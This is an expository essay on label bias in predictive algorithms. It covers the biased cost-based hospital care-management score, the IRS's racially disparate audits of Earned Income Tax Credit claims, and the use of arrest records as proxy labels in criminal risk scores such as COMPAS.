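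The patients picked by the third model accounted for a smaller share of total costs than those picked by the first. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice of label, since saving money was one of the programme's aims. But they point out that these programmes mainly prevent sudden deteriorations that end in expensive hospital care, and the third model did nearly as well as the first on avoidable costs (18.2% against 18.7%). A hospital that switched to the health label would therefore lose little of the programme's potential savings.

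Doctors could have corrected for the score's bias, since they decided about everyone between the two cut-offs. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, a statistically indistinguishable result. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have made it 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules that the researchers could not observe, so the comparison does not isolate the doctors' judgement, but it gives little reason to think that the doctors corrected much of the bias.

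### The developer and the regulators respond

When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the developer, it repeated their analysis on its own national data, which covered 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together, the two teams then kept the sample, inputs and training procedure but replaced the label, future cost, with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. The experiment used stored data, and the developer had not yet put the new label into its product when the study appeared.

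The study did not name the company, but others soon identified it as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive on 25 October 2019. In the passage Government Technology quotes, they told the company to show that the product, Impact Pro, was not racially discriminatory, or to stop using it.

UnitedHealth had welcomed the study for confirming that its model was "highly predictive of cost", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The model did predict cost well, but cost was the wrong target. The company added that the score was one of many pieces of information used to choose patients, and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient was the most important. That does not fit the enrolment figures well, although those came from a single hospital.

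An industry analyst, Cynthia Burghard, raised the same difficulty in the article. She asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how this one medical centre had used it, since good practice is to combine several kinds of information. The developer's own replication partly answers her question by showing that the scores were miscalibrated for health across the country, however individual hospitals used them. But a hospital that relied on the scores less than this one did would have passed on less of the bias, and so done less harm.

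### Turning the study into a procedure

Two years later, *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) turned the method into four steps that any organisation could follow: inventory its algorithms, screen them for bias, retrain the biased ones, and prevent the problem from recurring. It defines an algorithm as biased if people with the same score have different basic needs depending on their race or another sensitive attribute.

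The inventory comes first because many organisations do not know which algorithms they use. Under the playbook, it covers any quantitative information given to a decision-maker to inform a decision, so it includes simple points systems as well as machine learning. The people compiling the inventory can interview staff and search databases for variable names containing words such as "score" or "risk". A senior manager should then be responsible for keeping it up to date.

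The auditor begins screening by writing down each algorithm's ideal target and its actual one. Finding the actual target can take some investigation. In the playbook's example, the head of a health team calls a program a "risk engine" and, when asked what it predicts, answers "risk". The auditor has to read the developer's promotional material to learn that it predicts next year's costs. Obermeyer and colleagues give six examples from their work with hospitals, insurers and government agencies.

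| Algorithm | Ideal target | Actual target | Why the difference may affect groups unequally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care management score | Health needs and benefit from extra care | Total cost of care | Less money goes to Black patients with the same needs |
| Emergency Severity Index | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating and the resources the patient is likely to use | Use of resources varies with race and insurance |
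| 6-Clicks Mobility Score, for deciding where patients go after hospital | Inability to live at home without help | Physical mobility and daily activities | The same loss of mobility is harder on people with low incomes |
| Prediction of missed appointments | Choosing not to come | Any missed appointment | Some groups have more trouble reaching the clinic |
| Prediction of new disease | The start of the disease | A diagnosis code on an insurance claim | Coding depends on the doctor, the hospital and the insurance |
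| Kellgren-Lawrence grade for knee arthritis | Severity of the arthritis | Severity that a radiologist sees on an X-ray | Radiologists miss causes of pain that affect underserved groups |

They rate the risk of bias as high in all six. At this stage the rating is a hypothesis, used to decide which algorithm to test first.

The test is a chart that ranks people by score, in percentiles or tenths, along the horizontal axis. The vertical axis shows the average of some measure of the ideal target, with a separate line for each group. If the lines coincide, the groups have similar needs at the same score. If the line for Black patients is above the line for white patients, as it was for chronic conditions, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. If the chart is unclear, the auditor can run a statistical test on the people above the cut-off for the decision. An organisation that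 has not recorded race can estimate it from names and addresses.

Obermeyer and colleagues recommend drawing the chart with the actual target first. This can reveal a model that has the right target but predicts it poorly for some groups, often because those groups were under-represented in the training data. They compare this to pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin and performed poorly for Black patients. A good result on the actual target is not enough, and the auditor should also draw the chart with the ideal target.

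Calibration is sometimes the wrong thing to measure. In emergency department triage, staff decide which patients the medical team sees first, and nearly every department in the country uses the Emergency Severity Index to do it. Quickly assessing someone who turns out to be fine does little harm, but a patient with a critical condition who waits may die. In a care management programme, giving a place to someone who doesn't need it takes it from someone else. For triage, therefore, the auditor should look mainly at *sensitivity*, the share of critical patients whom the algorithm catches. If 100 white and 100 Black patients arrived with critical conditions and the algorithm caught 90 and 75 of them (invented figures), the sensitivities would be 90% and 75%, and 25 critically ill Black patients would wait, compared with 10 white patients.

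To apply this at one large medical centre, Obermeyer and colleagues asked emergency doctors and experienced nurses which conditions they would not want to miss. Doctors and data scientists translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes they could find in the hospital's records. The existing index caught critical conditions much better in white patients than in Black patients. The playbook gives no figures for the difference.

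An organisation that finds a biased algorithm can often retrain it on the measure that exposed the bias, because that measure is already in the organisation's data. If it can't, it can buy or collect new data, or stop using the algorithm. After any change, it should redraw the chart with the new scores.

To prevent new problems, Obermeyer and colleagues recommend a safe way for staff to report concerns and a permanent team to carry out regular audits. The organisation should also document both targets, the training population and the performance for each group for every algorithm. Much of this resembles the pipeline cards, but the chart goes further by letting a team that has documented a doubtful proxy measure how much harm the proxy does.

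The playbook also claims that wrong targets are "far more common" as a cause of bias than models that aim at the right target and miss. It bases this on its authors' experience with dozens of organisations, but does not say how many algorithms they examined or how they selected them. Researchers known for finding one kind of fault will also probably get more requests to look for it. The claim is plausible, but it is not a measured rate.

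### Which patients the score gets wrong

The chart averages over everyone with a given score, so it cannot show for which kinds of patient the model is inaccurate. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, looked for such patients in synthetic data released by the 2019 study's team. The data contain 48,784 artificial patient-years, 11% of them for Black patients, generated from the original records.

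Modenesi and colleagues divided the records into "pockets" of similar patients. To measure similarity, they trained a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, to predict each patient's number of chronic conditions. Each tree repeatedly splits the patients by their features until they are in small groups. Patients who often land in the same group are alike in the features that help predict illness, even if they differ in others. Modenesi and colleagues formed the pockets on one part of the data and measured the errors on another, so that they would not mistake chance patterns in the first part for findings. They used neither race nor sex to form the pockets.

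They compared three predictions of illness. One was the commercial cost score, which they converted into an expected number of conditions. The other two came from models they trained on the same inputs, one with costs as the label and one with chronic conditions.

The converted commercial score was accurate on average but wrong in all five groups of patients. It predicted 1.35 conditions per patient overall, and the records showed 1.36, because the errors in different groups cancelled out. It predicted 0.78 conditions too few in the group with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, which held a third of the records, and between 0.19 and 0.72 too many in the four healthier groups. A second grouping isolated the 3% of patients with the most earlier conditions and kidney disease. For them, the score predicted 4.3 conditions and the records showed 7.7.

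The score underestimated Black patients' number of conditions by 0.65 more than white patients'. Modenesi and colleagues found two patterns behind this gap. First, 49% of Black patients' records fell in the pocket where the score underestimated everyone's conditions, compared with 33% of white patients' records. Second, within that pocket, the score underestimated Black patients by 0.61 conditions more than white patients. Raising all the scores in the pocket would help with the first problem but not the second.

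Training on conditions instead of costs helped with both problems. It reduced the overall gap between Black and white patients by 0.47 conditions, leaving a small gap of 0.13, and the audit found no errors in any pocket for the health-label model. The cost-label model also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, a problem the health-label model did not have. An auditor who compared only racial groups would have missed this difference between women and men.

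These results agree with the 2019 study and add detail, but they do not independently confirm it, because the synthetic data are modeled on the same hospital's records. The commercial score was also never meant to predict how many conditions a patient has, so the errors depend partly on how the score was converted into that number.

### The target or the inputs?

Obermeyer and colleagues tell auditors to concentrate on the target variable rather than the algorithm's inputs. Their evidence is the cost score, which reproduced the difference in spending between Black and white patients even though race was not an input. If the target is a biased proxy, they write, the algorithm will be biased whatever its inputs. If the target is ideal, race and postcode may even be worth including because they can make the prediction more accurate. Like Gillis, they think that removing features achieves little.

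The choice of inputs can still make a biased target more harmful. In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (2024), Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl used the same synthetic data to train a model to predict costs without using race as an input. At the 55th percentile of its scores, white patients had higher costs than Black patients, so the model failed the calibration test even for its own label. Adding race to the inputs, as a conscientious developer might do to fix this, made the two groups' costs equal at that percentile but widened the gap in chronic conditions.

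Adding race as a feature allowed the model to learn that Black patients cost less than white patients with otherwise similar records. The model therefore gave Black patients lower scores. This was correct for predicting costs, but it meant that a Black patient had to be even sicker to reach the cut-off.

The playbook's advice still holds for the order of an audit. An auditor has to check the target first, because they cannot judge whether a feature helps or harms a group without knowing whether the target is sound. But a model that is "biased whatever its inputs" can still be more biased with some inputs than with others. An auditor who found the cost label and stopped there would not notice that adding race had made the bias worse.

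### Are the scores enough?

In the Brookings article *To Stop Algorithmic Bias, We First Have to Define It* (2021), Bembeneck, Nissan and Obermeyer argue that regulators can audit algorithms "simply based on the scores they produce". Regulators would only check whether an algorithm predicts its ideal target accurately for every group. They would not have to regulate its inputs or understand the many possible reasons for a bias. Companies could also keep their trade secrets, because regulators would not need to inspect how the algorithm works.

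Taken literally, this is too strong, because the auditor also needs data on the outcome that matters, as the article itself later says. At the hospital, this meant linking the scores to diagnoses and laboratory results for almost 50,000 people. A regulator might be able to demand such records, but a patients' organisation usually could not.

With those data, an auditor can show that a score is biased without seeing the model, but finding the cause is harder. If Black patients are sicker than white patients with the same score, the label may be wrong, the training data may have contained too few Black patients, or the features may describe them less accurately. To tell whether the label is the cause, the auditor has to know the model's actual target and repeat the test with it. The 2019 study counts against the later article on this point, though Obermeyer co-wrote both. It says that without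 the training data, the objective and the method of prediction, researchers "can only guess as to the actual mechanisms".

In this case, knowing the label alone would have been nearly enough to diagnose the bias. A company can disclose its label without revealing its code, so a regulator who wants to order a remedy should at least require that disclosure. Testing a remedy takes more than the label, and the 84% reduction required the developer's training data and cooperation.

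Ragnedda and Ruiu object on different grounds. They argue that an audit may certify an unequal policy if it starts after an institution has chosen its objective. They want every important audit to record who defined the problem, which alternatives those people considered, and why they thought the proxy represented the social goal. They also want it to establish who controls the system, who benefits from it, who is harmed by its errors, and how people can contest a decision.

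A weakness of the chart is that someone has to say what the ideal target is. If a hospital declared that its programme existed only to reduce spending, cost would be the ideal target and the score would pass the test. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of ideal target reflects values, and they advise organisations to consult patients and other outsiders. But they leave the decision to the organisation, and their test can only check a target against the purpose the organisation has declared.

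### When sick people have no diagnosis

Measures of health have a similar problem to costs. Medical records show an "active chronic condition" only if a doctor has diagnosed it, and people who struggle to get care are less likely to be diagnosed. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists underdiagnosis and barriers to access among the known distortions in medical data. A critic could say that the 2019 study replaced one biased label with another.

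This objection probably strengthens the study's main finding. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the true figure at the 97th percentile is higher than 4.8, and the score is more biased than the study reported. The objection is more serious for the remedy, because a model trained on diagnoses will give low scores to people with undiagnosed illnesses, who may need the programme most.

The playbook recommends *triangulating*, or repeating the chart with several measures that have different weaknesses. A doctor's habits affect who is diagnosed with diabetes more than they affect the result of a blood test. When Obermeyer and colleagues plotted blood sugar, cholesterol, kidney function, blood pressure and blood count against the score, Black patients were sicker at most score levels on most of the measures. They admit that this does not remove the problem entirely, because a clinic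 can measure blood pressure only in patients who turn up.

Agreement between measures is therefore weaker evidence if they all share a flaw. Mhasawade and colleagues conclude that their method needs at least one unbiased measure to identify a biased one, and that it is unclear what an auditor could do without one. Even an unbiased measure can mislead if it is noisy. In their simulations, the same unfair model showed a smaller gap when they tested it against a noisier measure, so the true gap may be large even when a noisy measure shows a small one.

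*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a test that can work with imperfect measures of the ideal target. The auditor chooses one or more acceptable measures and an outcome that the model should not predict. The model passes only if its predictions fit every acceptable measure better than they fit the unwanted outcome, by a statistically significant margin. An auditor of a health score could use high spending as the unwanted outcome and diagnoses and laboratory results as the acceptable measures. In a trial on university admissions, the test showed that a model predicted the acceptable measures better than it predicted gender, but could not show the same for race. A failure like this is inconclusive, and a model could pass despite a distortion shared by all the acceptable measures.

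New measurements can cover people who are missing from the records. One of the playbook's partner organisations wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to people with uncontrolled diabetes. The usual approach is to train a model on all patients to predict a high blood sugar result, which in effect counts untested patients as healthy. The partner instead trained its model only on tested patients, then used it to score the untested ones. This assumes that untested people resemble tested people with similar records, so the partner planned to send home testing kits to the untested patients with the highest scores. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, the patients the model identified were disproportionately people of colour and people from poorer neighbourhoods.

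## US tax audits and the choice between two ways of defining the target

The hospital score predicted the wrong thing, costs instead of health. A target can also have the wrong form, because a model can predict either whether something will happen or how much of it there will be. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) makes both choices when it decides which tax returns to audit. It can look for wrongly claimed benefits or for any unpaid tax, and it can rank returns by the chance of an error or by the dollars at stake. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it does not record anyone's race.

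### Where the gap is

In a tax audit, the IRS asks a taxpayer, usually by mail, to prove the figures on a return. If no reply arrives in time, the IRS generally disallows the claim. Many audits take place before the IRS pays a refund, which a poor family may need for rent.

Researchers could not study racial disparities in tax audits for years because tax returns are private and the IRS keeps its selection methods confidential. According to Stanford HAI (2023), that changed when President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess how their programmes affect racial equity. Treasury economists then worked with a Stanford team on anonymised records of 148 million returns for 2014, about 0.5% of which the IRS had audited.

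Most of the gap is among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low- and middle-income workers that is larger for those with children. The credit is *refundable*, meaning that if it exceeds the tax a person owes, the government pays them the difference. By the more cautious of two estimates, the IRS audited 3.0% of Black claimants and 1.0% of other claimants. Among people who did not claim the credit, the rates were 0.4% and 0.3%.

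Earlier writers had suspected that the IRS audits Black taxpayers more because they claim the Earned Income Tax Credit more often. In the decomposition that Elzayn and colleagues prefer, the difference in claim rates explains only about a fifth of the overall audit gap, while racial differences in audit rates among claimants explain 70% to 73%. In other decompositions, the share explained by differences among claimants ranges from 32% to 83%.

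### Estimating race from a name and an address

The researchers used a method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black. Census data give the share of people with each surname who are Black and the racial make-up of each block group, a neighbourhood of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. Mortgage applications show how common each first name is among Black and other applicants.

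Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black, so the odds are 40 to 60, or 2/3. If the taxpayer's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, the odds double to 4/3. If Black people are also three times as likely as others to live in the taxpayer's neighbourhood, the odds triple to 4, which is a probability of 80%. With *F* for the first name, *S* for the surname, *G* for the neighbourhood, and *B* and *N* for Black and non-Black:

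P(*B* | *F*, *S*, *G*) / P(*N* | *F*, *S*, *G*) = [P(*B* | *S*) / P(*N* | *S*)] × [P(*F* | *B*) / P(*F* | *N*)] × [P(*G* | *B*) / P(*G* | *N*)]

Multiplying the three ratios assumes that first names, surnames and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which Elzayn and colleagues concede is probably false. Usable data on at least one of the three was missing for 27% of returns.

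To check the estimates, the team matched about 2.5 million returns to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. The probabilities were broadly accurate, though somewhat too low for people claiming the EITC. They were much less reliable as yes-or-no labels. If the researchers had labelled everyone with a probability of at least 50% as Black, they would have missed 32% of Black taxpayers, and 35% of the people they labelled Black would not have been Black.

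They therefore kept the probabilities and calculated the gap in two ways. The *probabilistic* estimate splits each return between the groups, so a return whose filer has an 80% probability of being Black counts as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one. The *linear* estimate fits a straight line to audit rates against probability, then takes the difference between the line's values at 0% and 100%. An invented example with 2,000 returns shows how each estimate goes wrong.

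| | 1,000 returns with a probability of 80% | 1,000 returns with a probability of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Black taxpayers | 800, of whom the IRS audits 28 | 200, of whom the IRS audits 6 |
| Other taxpayers | 200, of whom the IRS audits 3 | 800, of whom the IRS audits 8 |
| All audits | 31 | 14 |

The true audit rates are 3.4% for Black taxpayers and 1.1% for others, a gap of 2.3 percentage points. A researcher who knows only the probabilities and the bottom row has to estimate this gap. The probabilistic method gives 0.8 × 31 + 0.2 × 14 = 27.6 audits for Black taxpayers and 17.4 for others, a gap of only 1.0 point, because it counts some audits of Black taxpayers as audits of other people. The linear method starts from the 1.7-point rise in the audit rate as the probability rises from 20% to 80%, and extends it to 2.8 points over the full range from 0% to 100%. This estimate is too high because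 the IRS audits people of both races more often in the first column, perhaps because they are poorer, and the method includes that difference in the racial gap.

Elzayn and colleagues prove when the two estimates bracket the truth. Let *Y* be 1 for an audited return and 0 otherwise, *B* be 1 for a Black taxpayer and 0 otherwise, *b* the estimated probability and *D* the true gap. If the probabilities are calibrated, then in large samples:

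probabilistic estimate = *D* − E[Cov(*Y*, *B* | *b*)] / Var(*B*)

linear estimate = *D* + E[Cov(*Y*, *b* | *B*)] / Var(*b*)

The first covariance is positive if the IRS audits Black people more often than others with the same estimated probability of being Black. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, the IRS audits those with higher estimated probabilities more often. When both are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates. Both were positive in the North Carolina data, for all taxpayers and for people claiming the EITC. Nationally, the estimates were 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, which give the range of 2.9 to 4.7 times.

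The small gap among people who did not claim the credit is less certain, because the researchers could not establish that the second covariance was positive for this group, and the group's true gap in North Carolina was slightly above the national upper estimate. The main result held when the researchers corrected the probabilities using the voter records, used addresses alone, or looked at other years between 2010 and 2018.

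The lack of data on race also hampers research on other parts of the tax system. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) proposes another method and applies it to the deduction for home mortgage interest. Earlier studies had found that white taxpayers benefit disproportionately from the deduction, but had not determined by how much.

### Three taxpayers, three targets

Suppose the IRS has time to audit only one of three people who claim the EITC. Ana claims a niece who may not have lived with her long enough. Ben claims two children who may live mostly with their mother. Carl, a builder, may have hidden most of his income, which would also make his credit too large.

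| | Chance of an error | Size of the error | Expected over-claimed credits | Expected unpaid tax, including credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | $1,000, all in credits | $800 | $800 |
| Ben | 50% | $4,000, all in credits | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Carl | 30% | $20,000, including $3,000 in credits | $900 | $6,000 |

A model that predicts the chance of an error above $200 selects Ana. This is *classification*, because the label has two categories, and her $1,000 error gets the same label as Carl's $20,000 one. Predicting an amount is *regression*. A regression model that predicts over-claimed credits changes the form of the target and selects Ben. One that predicts all unpaid tax also changes what the target measures, and it selects Carl.

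### Changing the subject: credits or all unpaid tax

Ordinary audits produce selective labels, so Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits of returns that the IRS had picked at random between 2010 and 2014 and checked almost line by line. Using the returns that claimed the EITC, they trained one model to predict over-claimed refundable credits in dollars and another to predict all unpaid tax. They then selected the top 1.45% under each model, matching the real audit rate. They also ranked people by the true amounts, as a perfect model would.

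| Target | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Unpaid tax found per year | Cost of examiners' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-claimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $2.3 billion | $13 million |
| All unpaid tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $4.1 billion | $134 million |
| Over-claimed credits, perfect model | 2.31% | 1.23% | $4.0 billion | $23 million |
| All unpaid tax, perfect model | 0.74% | 1.63% | $8.9 billion | $99 million |

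Changing the target from credits to all unpaid tax reverses the gap and increases the unpaid tax found by almost 80%. The two targets select returns with different errors. Among returns chosen by a perfect model of credits, 80% wrongly claimed a child or other dependent, and among those chosen by a perfect model of all unpaid tax, 86% under-reported business income. Errors about dependents were more common among Black claimants (27% against 16%). Elzayn and colleagues suggest that family structure contributes, since the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help to support that child. The taxpayers who under-reported the most business income were disproportionately non-Black.

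The IRS's model is confidential, so the claim that its target caused the real gap is partly an inference. According to government documents, the main selection program, the Dependent Database, is meant to find people who are not eligible for refundable credits. The simulated model of credits also comes close to the real audit rates of 3.0% and 1.0%. Differences in the total amount of unpaid tax do not explain the gap, because the IRS audited Black claimants more often than others who owed similar amounts.

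Prediction errors also seem to add to the gap, since even a perfect model of credits would produce a smaller gap than the real one. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a taxpayer is related to a child, and the father's social security number was missing for 54% of Black claimants, compared with 37% of others. When the researchers removed six important features closely related to race from their own model of credits, the gap shrank substantially and the model performed about as well as before. Removing features helped less in Gillis's simulation of a lender, and neither result shows what it would do in the IRS's own model.

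### Changing the form: chance or dollars

The definition of the target has a clearer effect on how audits are distributed by income than by race. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) used the same random audits to study taxpayers at all income levels. Top earners were the most likely to understate their tax by more than $200, and they understated it by the largest average amount. Yet in 2014 the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than everyone except those with incomes near $1 million.

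The researchers first trained classification models to predict whether a taxpayer had an understatement of more than $200. More flexible models were more accurate, but moved audits further towards low- and middle-income taxpayers. Adding standard fairness methods reduced some of the differences between income groups, but sharply reduced revenue. Switching to regression, which predicts the size of the understatement, moved audits towards high earners, roughly in line with the true distribution of unpaid tax. It also raised significantly more revenue than classification without the fairness methods. The random audits probably miss some evasion by the rich, so even the regression model may have selected too few of them for audit.

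The same switch from regression to classification does not explain the racial gap in audits. The working-paper version of *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023) listed minimising the "no-change rate", the share of audits that leave the tax bill unchanged, among the policies that tend to increase audits of Black taxpayers. The published version tested classification with a threshold of $100. Compared with regression, classification raised the audit rate of Black taxpayers relative to others when the target was all unpaid tax, but narrowed the gap when the target was over-claimed credits, which the IRS apparently pursues.

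The no-change rate is also a possible source of label bias. An audit that ends because the taxpayer never replied counts as a change even though nobody has confirmed an error, and Elzayn and colleagues note that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. According to Financial Planning's *IRS tax audits may show unintended racial, ethnic bias*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, warned that planning audits from past results could favour auditing returns whose filers tend not to respond. It advised the IRS to calculate several no-change rates, including one that excludes audits where the taxpayer never replied.

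### The case for auditing credits

Audits of credits are cheap. Examiners' time cost about $23 for an ordinary return claiming the EITC and $370 for one with substantial business income. In the simulation, audits chosen using the model of credits found about $177 for each dollar of examiners' time, compared with about $31 for the model of all unpaid tax. An agency that can spend another $121 million gains $1.8 billion by switching to the model of all unpaid tax, but one with a fixed staff would have to audit far fewer people and could find less. Elzayn and colleagues accept that the IRS would probably have to cut the number of these audits in the short term. They suggest it might later check more business deductions by post.

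An agency can take this reasoning too far. When Black, Elzayn and colleagues selected audits for the highest return on their cost, nearly all the audits fell on lower-income taxpayers, even though the model predicted dollar amounts.

The credit also has a high rate of *improper payments*, which go to people who are ineligible or receive too much. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* reports that the rate rose from 24% in 2020 to 32% in 2022 and that many of the errors are honest mistakes. Heavy auditing of the credit dates from a 1997 deal in which House Republicans and the Clinton administration preserved its funding in return for stricter enforcement. Federal law requires agencies to measure improper payments, so the IRS must audit some claims at random. But Elzayn and colleagues point out that Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize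 over-claimed credits over other unpaid tax when it chooses ordinary audits.

### What the IRS did next

The IRS commissioner acknowledged the racial disparity in May 2023. The agency was considering "optimizing on broader tax issues rather than focusing on EITC overclaims", according to a statement quoted by L.A. Focus. In 2024, the GAO found no evidence that the IRS had comprehensively reviewed the rules and filters in the Dependent Database, according to FedScoop's *IRS's AI system to flag returns for audit may include unintended bias*.

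The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, TIGTA, described the changes in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). The division responsible for most of these audits started 86,521 of them in fiscal 2024, down 53% from 183,607 the year before. The IRS also introduced a new scoring model and planned to test two machine-learning models. One would still select returns by eligibility for refundable credits. The other, which the IRS began testing in August 2024, looks for false business expenses on returns that claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, partly to explore the finding about total unpaid tax. The IRS had set no goal for reducing the disparity, and TIGTA warned that without one the IRS could not judge its success. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

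Since then, the IRS has had fewer people to do the more expensive audits. It lost thousands of auditors and other staff, and its audits collected $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. The improper payment rate for refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025, or about $28.1 billion (Cohn, 2026, *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*). Both changes strengthen the case for cheap audits of credits.

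Hood (2026) reports in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that in September 2026 audits still fell mainly on the richest and the poorest taxpayers, and that middle earners were the least likely to be audited. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the IRS was using AI for hundreds of purposes and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them. Audit rates by income cannot show whether the racial gap has narrowed. To find out, outsiders would need the results of the yearly monitoring that the IRS promised in 2025.

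## Arrest records as labels in criminal risk scores

After an arrest, an American judge often has to decide whether to hold the defendant in jail until trial, and wants to know whether that person would commit another crime if released. Police records show only arrests, so developers usually train risk scores to predict a new arrest, as a proxy target for a new offence. The IRS audits some tax returns at random, which gave researchers a sample of errors that did not depend on anyone's earlier suspicions, but nobody can pick released defendants at random and find out every crime they committed.

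### What both sides of the COMPAS dispute took for granted

According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Northpointe's guide for practitioners said the company's widely used COMPAS score predicts "a new misdemeanor or felony offense" within two years. But when Northpointe tested the score in 2009, it counted arrests that led to a charge rather than all offenses.

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores of more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the following two years. The table counts medium and high scores as "higher risk".

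| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

They considered the score biased because of the first two rows. Critics replied that the third row was nearly equal and that the score was calibrated. Both sides were counting arrests, as was *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), which found a mistake in how the journalists had applied the two-year limit. The mistake left too many people with new arrests in the data and made the rearrest rate look too high.

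*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that COMPAS is unbiased as a measure of rearrest but biased as a measure of reoffending. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell (2020) developed a way to test how much conclusions about fairness depend on the gap between rearrest and reoffending. The auditor assumes that some share of each group offended without being caught, recalculates the fairness measures, and repeats this with different shares.

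In ProPublica's counts, 505 of the 854 white defendants rated higher risk had a new arrest and 349 did not. Suppose a fifth of the white defendants with no new arrest had committed a crime, whatever their score, and every Black defendant who reoffended had been arrested. Then 575 of the 854 white defendants (67%) reoffended, compared with 63% of the Black defendants with the same rating, and the gap in the third row reverses. If instead a fifth of the Black defendants with no new arrest had reoffended and none of the white defendants with no new arrest had, the figures would be 70% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. The COMPAS data cannot show which assumption is closer to the truth.

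### Which crimes lead to an arrest

Ample evidence shows that racial minorities are more likely to be arrested for drug and traffic offences, which police go looking for. Many researchers therefore prefer to test risk scores against arrests for violent crime. They argue that officers have less discretion over these crimes, and that the racial make-up of the people arrested roughly matches victims' descriptions of offenders in surveys.

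*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined violent crimes that police in 16 states had reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. These reports describe the offender even when police arrest nobody. The researchers kept only incidents with one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white, and calculated how often each type of crime led to an arrest.

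| Crime | Incidents | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

A good arrest label would capture most offences, and an equal share of them in each group. Arrests for murder come closest to this. Arrests for rape capture almost the same share of offences in both groups but miss about three quarters of the reported crimes. Arrests for aggravated assault capture more of the crimes, but the share differs between the groups. Arrests for robbery miss most of the crimes, and the share they capture also differs between the groups.

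In these data, a model trained on arrests for assault or robbery would tend to underestimate offending by Black people relative to white people, which is the opposite of the bias usually suspected. A model trained on drug arrests would probably overestimate it. The general COMPAS score covers both violent and non-violent crimes, so it may well be a biased measure of reoffending, but the size and direction of any bias are unclear.

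Much of the gap comes from where the crimes took place. Memphis police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, compared with 54% for police in and around Nashville. Within each area, the arrest rates for Black and white offenders were similar. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a white offender, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide rate for Black offenders. Detroit had the same effect in Michigan. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. Departments may also record crimes differently.

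Some of the gap remained within individual police departments. The researchers tried to explain it by the circumstances of each crime, such as whether there was a weapon or whether the victim knew the offender. Their estimate of the effect of race changed in size, and sometimes in direction, depending on which incidents they included. An auditor therefore can't correct the label by multiplying one group's arrests by a fixed number.

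The study also covers only crimes that police knew about. In a national survey for 2019, victims said they had reported about two in five violent crimes. Most Hispanic people appear in the data as white, and some departments may not report incidents that ended without an arrest.

Even so, with variation this large, a risk score trained on Tennessee's arrests would probably underestimate the risk of the kinds of defendant who are more common in Memphis. A score trained on all violent arrests could underestimate the risk from sex offenders, because so few rapes lead to an arrest. Equalising a score's errors on rearrest could make its errors on reoffending less equal.

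### Five ways a label can mislead

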